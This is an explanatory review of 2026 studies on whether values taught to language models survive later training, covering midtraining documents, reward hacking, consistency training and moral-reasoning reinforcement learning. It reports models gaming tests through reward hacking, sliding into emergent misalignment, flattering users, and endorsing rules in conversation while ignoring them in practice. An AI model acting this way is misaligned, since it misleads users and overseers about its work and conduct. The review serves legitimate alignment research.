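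Several studies from 2026 tested how firmly trained-in values hold, mostly with values taught through midtraining documents. Some found large differences between what a model endorses and what it does.

### Charter or profit

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading runs to ships' crews. A clerk can follow a charter or maximize profit. The charter excludes crews that lack the skill or specialty a run requires, or that have already completed three runs that week. Among the rest, it favours the crew with the fewest runs that year, with further rules for ties. The charter never mentions cost, whereas a clerk who maximizes profit picks the crew with the lowest total price.

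Suppose two crews qualify for a run. One has made 7 runs this year and asks for 500 coins, and the other has made 12 and asks for 330. The charter requires the clerk to choose the first crew, but choosing the second would be more profitable. If the first crew asked for only 300 coins, both motives would lead to the same choice, and an observer couldn't tell which one the clerk was following.

The researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. They trained a second copy on documents about clerks who maximize profit, and a control copy only on unrelated text. After general instruction training, they fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. In two further versions, they replaced 164 of these ambiguous examples (2 percent) with assignments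 where the motives conflict and the answer follows one of them. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each copy followed the charter when the two motives favoured different crews. In most other cases, it chose the cheapest crew.

| Midtraining documents | Ambiguous examples only | 2 percent favour profit | 2 percent favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90 | 13 | 92 |
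| Unrelated | 37 | 5 | 77 |
| About profit | 5 | 0 | 38 |

When all the examples were ambiguous, the documents largely determined which motive the model followed, much as in the cheese experiment. But 164 examples that favoured profit reduced charter-following from 90 to 13 percent. Increasing midtraining to a billion tokens of documents hardly helped, and the rate still fell from 89 to 17 percent.

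This result is less strange than the 2 percent figure makes it seem. Following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew give the same answer on 8,028 of the fine-tuning examples. The 164 examples where they conflict were therefore the only evidence about the motive, and all of them favoured profit. The result is still worrying, because a developer can't inspect every training example, and some probably reward the wrong motive.

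The effect of the profit documents held up somewhat better. After 164 examples that favoured the charter, the copy trained on the profit documents still chose the cheapest crew 46 percent of the time. It followed the charter 38 percent of the time, while the control did so 77 percent of the time. Baines and colleagues also call this a reversal, although the copy still slightly favoured profit. When 10 percent of the examples in a mixture favoured each motive, most of the documents' effect disappeared in both directions.

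The conflicting examples also made the charter-trained model follow the charter much less often as the extra cost of the charter's crew rose. Before, the extra cost had barely affected how often it did so.

The researchers quizzed the 90 percent model and the 13 percent model on the charter, asked them how they would choose a crew, and posed everyday conflicts between rules and profit, such as a fairness policy that entitles one supplier to the next order when another is cheaper. The two models scored almost the same on everything. A model can evidently know a set of rules and endorse it in conversation while ignoring it at work.

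### Rules without practice

Seven of the charter's rules can decide which crew gets a run. In another experiment, every fine-tuning example followed the charter even when another crew was cheaper, but two of the seven rules, the weekly limit and one of the tie-breaks, never affected the answer. The midtraining documents covered both of these rules.

All the models followed the five practised rules almost perfectly, including the control, which was not trained on any charter documents. Training on the documents raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two rules from 19 to 53 percent, and raised the rate for Google's Gemma 3 27B from 26 to 37 percent. A lack of varied wording can't easily explain this weak transfer, because the documents came in 68 types, from logbooks to press releases, and covered 36 kinds of situation.

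Some of the transfer also depended on demonstrations in the documents. About half the documents worked through a specific case, and the gains on the two unpractised rules shrank when the researchers replaced worked cases of those rules with general descriptions. A smaller Gemma model, trained on documents with every worked case removed and then fine-tuned on ambiguous examples, followed the charter 37 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent after the full set of documents and 22 percent without any.

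Fine-tuning a model on some rules can make it follow others less often. The researchers wrote documents about "Python 4", a fictional programming language with eight unusual rules, and demonstrated four of them in fine-tuning. GLM-4.5-Air's use of the other four fell from 75 percent before fine-tuning to 50 percent after training on 1,024 examples. For the smallest model, it fell from 48 to 9 percent. Perhaps the models learned from the examples that Python 4 programs don't follow the other four rules.

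The dispatch documents also had less influence when the researchers replaced fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They rewarded a Gemma 4 model only on ambiguous assignments, so the reward did not favour profit over the charter. When the model answered without reasoning first, the documents raised charter-following by only 8 points, compared with at least 20 after fine-tuning on examples. When it reasoned first, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the documents, but then chose the cheapest crew. The researchers don't know whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was disregarding them.

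### How far the dispatch results apply

Baines and colleagues trained most versions only once, and their main task is much simpler than real work. They built their methods from public descriptions and expect frontier companies to have more effective ones. The charter may be an especially hard value to instil, because a tie-break based on deferrals has less moral weight than honesty.

Their replication of Anthropic's midtraining experiment with email assistants had less bleak results. The researchers reversed some of the fine-tuning conversations so that the responses opposed the intended values. With none reversed, Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved in 6 percent of tests if it had trained on the midtraining documents and in 44 percent if it hadn't. With 2 percent reversed, the rates were 31 and 65 percent. With 20 percent reversed, the documents no longer helped much, and the rate rose to 67 percent,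 about the same as before any of this training.

The values held better here than the charter did, but the comparison isn't fair. The other 98 percent of the email assistant's conversations supported the intended values, whereas the ambiguous dispatch examples supported neither motive. A developer might therefore get more protection from examples that clearly favour the right value than from more documents about it.

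The team also repeated the cheese experiment on six models, with affordability and support for America as the two values. They asked whether documents and chats together did more than the sum of their separate effects. If $T$ is how strongly a model shows the value, the quantity of interest is

$$T_{\text{both}}-T_{\text{chats only}}-T_{\text{documents only}}+T_{\text{neither}}.$$

The effect was clearly positive in 6 of the 12 cases, marginally positive in one, and indistinguishable from zero in the other five. Documents can therefore influence which value a model learns from ambiguous examples, but a developer can't rely on this.

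### A belief that survives questioning

Reward hacking means gaming the training score, for instance by making a program exit before the tests can run. Models that learn to do this sometimes begin to misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. One remedy is to tell the model during training that such hacks are acceptable. The model still learns to cheat on the tests, but it misbehaves less in other situations.

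In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether documents could provide the same protection in advance. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model seemed to accept this. It described reward hacking favourably when asked directly, applied the idea to related problems, and defended it in debates and against hostile instructions. It even approved of examples of its own cheating.

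The researchers then used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that cheating earned rewards. The models learned to cheat almost every time, with or without the documents. The documents increased misconduct in other situations, with runs scoring 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without them (higher scores mean more misconduct). A prompt that permitted cheating, by contrast, kept misconduct close to the level of models that never learned to cheat.

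The documents had already raised misconduct on one test before the reinforcement learning, but the difference remained without that test. The researchers suggest that the large number of documents about reward hacking may have strengthened the link the model had learned in pretraining between hacking and misalignment.

Documents did steer later learning when there was no existing association to overcome. The researchers wrote another set of documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After the same reinforcement learning, the model justified its moral choices by their consequences much more often. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had much effect alone.

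Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than override an old one. Their evidence fits this, but the two cases differ in other ways, and reward hacking may be unusually closely tied to ideas about bad AI. They used one model and one set of programming problems, and companies may train on far more documents than they did. The practical warning is better supported than the explanation, because a developer who relied on the questioning would have expected the opposite result.

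### Compassion after unrelated training

Later training can also weaken a value without opposing it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, taught compassion for animals to Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. They trained one copy on about 2,500 documents, such as institutional reports, that associate AI assistants with concern for animals. They trained another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. A language model scored both copies' answers to 26 questions about animal welfare. The table shows the scores in percent as the researchers trained the copies further on ordinary instruction data unrelated to animals.

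| Unrelated examples | Documents | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 |

The documents' large advantage disappeared. The document format may not have caused it, because the document-trained copy was trained on 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the other copy on only 0.19 million. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge this, but they still conclude that document training was more robust to later fine-tuning. Their numbers don't support that well, because after 2,500 unrelated examples the document-trained copy was still ahead but had lost 29 points, while the other had lost none.

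Unrelated training also raised the score of the copy trained on questions and answers, from 40 to 52 percent. So the test partly measures general skill at answering questions, and the final scores don't show how much compassion remained. A third copy with only the unrelated training would help separate that skill from compassion. In a separate experiment, after instruction training, models trained on documents about animals still showed more compassion towards humans than models trained on documents about urban density, which suggests that some of the effect can last.

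Another doubt is that the documents consistently present concern for animals as a route to efficiency and innovation. A model could learn from them to be kind because kindness is useful, which would give it little reason to be kind when that requires a sacrifice.

### Effects that last

In March 2026, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test on three copies of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. OpenAI, which published the paper, trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on documents about AIs that behave badly, and the third on neither. All three were then trained in mathematics, programming and other reasoning, with no safety training.

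On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the copies ranked as expected. On most chat tests, the two document-trained copies scored about the same, and at least as high as the third copy, but in a blackmail scenario the documents about good AIs worked better. On tests with software tools, the copies' averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind might help by making misalignment a more prominent concept for the model.

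Other studies report more durable effects. According to Brazilek and Tidmarsh, *Alignment Pretraining* found that training on documents about well-behaved AIs improved models' conduct even after later training. Baines and colleagues cite a finding by Kutasov and colleagues that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution can survive reinforcement learning.

The timing of training may explain some of the disagreement. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that models resist further training and drift back towards tendencies learned in pretraining. If so, a value that runs through pretraining should last longer than one added briefly afterwards. This would also fit the failure to override what Llama had learned about reward hacking. But Kutasov and colleagues added their documents after pretraining, so timing can't be the whole explanation.

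Rewarding good conduct directly may also work better than describing it. Jagadeesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness, then tried to undo the effects by prompting the model to play a harmful character. These prompts lowered its performance less than that of a model given the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning. Prompts that asked for helpful health advice improved both models about equally, so the first model hadn't simply become unresponsive to prompts.

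They then fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice. Its health answers got worse, though somewhat less than a comparison model's, and its behaviour in other areas held up far better. The researchers acknowledge that this protection could come from reinforcement learning in general, because the comparison model had received none. The result with harmful prompts is better evidence that the choice of traits mattered.

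What the later training rewards must matter too, since 164 examples could undo the charter training. But an effect can fade even when the later training doesn't conflict with it. OpenAI's later training was in reasoning, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh used ordinary instructions. None of these studies makes the comparison a developer would most like to see, which is to give the same model the same later training, once after training on documents and once after training that rewards behaviour.

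### Making a fault more consistent

A value that lasts isn't necessarily a good one. An assistant that recommended hiding overcharges however the question was worded would be perfectly consistent. A consistency loss measures only whether the assistant's answers agree with each other, so judging whether they are good requires another standard, such as whether customers get their money back.

Suppose a model flatters the user in 70 percent of its answers, and a developer trains it towards the majority of three independent answers. If $p$ is the chance of flattery in one answer, the chance that most of the three flatter is

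$$p^3+3p^2(1-p).$$

For $p=0.7$ this is 78 percent, so the training target is more flattering than the model. For $p=0.3$ it is 22 percent, so the target is less flattering than the model. Agreement therefore strengthens whatever the model already does most of the time.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven methods of consistency training on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the models to have particular faults. To make a model sycophantic, for instance, they trained it to confirm correct answers to arithmetic problems and checked that it also confirmed wrong ones. Some methods had the model choose or revise its own answers and then trained it on the results. Others trained it to respond to a prompt containing a misleading cue as it would to the same prompt without it.

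Consistency training reduced reward hacking in 63 percent of runs and emergent misalignment in 72 percent, but it reduced sycophancy in only 25 percent. One method, which trains a model's internal activations to match whether or not the prompt contains the cue, lowered reward hacking by 55 points but raised sycophancy by 19 points. Earlier researchers had used the same method to reduce sycophancy, but in models that usually answered the plain prompt honestly. In these runs, the answers to the plain prompt were often already sycophantic, so the training spread the sycophancy.

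Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy is a stable fault and reward hacking a fragile one. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the hacks varied widely. This difference isn't a complete explanation, because training a model on its own answers without selecting among them also reduced reward hacking. That training did not increase sycophancy, so the selection step may be responsible for the increase in sycophancy.

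The faults were artificial, and the danger depends on the starting model. Consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in Llama base models but had almost no effect on average in versions already trained as assistants. Scores for complying with harmful requests also rose in 489 of 494 runs, though they remained low on average. Developers would do well to correct known faults before consistency training and test for new ones afterwards.

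### Decisive but pliable

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried to improve a small Gemma 4 model's moral judgement by rewarding good arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both of the conflicting duties in each. The model argued each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, such as utilitarianism. It wrote eight arguments at a time and compared them in pairs, and the arguments it preferred earned a higher reward.

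The model was a reasonable judge of arguments. When it preferred the same argument in both orders of presentation, its choice matched human ratings 79 percent of the time. The table shows, in percent, how reinforcement learning changed its answers on other tests.

| Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5 | 6.2 |
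| Sides with the narrator, whichever person tells the story | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 |

The model became more decisive and less dependent on the order of the options. It used "must" and "should" more often and gave fewer reasons with "because". But it was almost as likely as before to tell both people in a quarrel that they were right, and slightly more likely to accept a questionable premise. Rescoring the answers with a larger model also showed greater acceptance of the user's framing than before.

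De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues think that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts starts from the premises in the prompt because that is the easiest way to reach one. They haven't tested this directly, but a trial without training is consistent with it. When they put four examples of decisive answers in the prompt, the original model changed its verdict with the order of the options only 2.1 percent of the time but accepted the user's framing in 29 percent of cases.

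The gain in consistency did not extend to pairs of arguments written by people. On those, the trained model's preference depended on the order of the arguments in 38.5 percent of pairs, up from 29.9 percent before training. The researchers trained only one size of model and ran each version once, but under two variants of the training, verdicts became steadier while sycophancy persisted. The drop on fables is weaker evidence, since it is only 3 points and the test accepts only one moral for each story.
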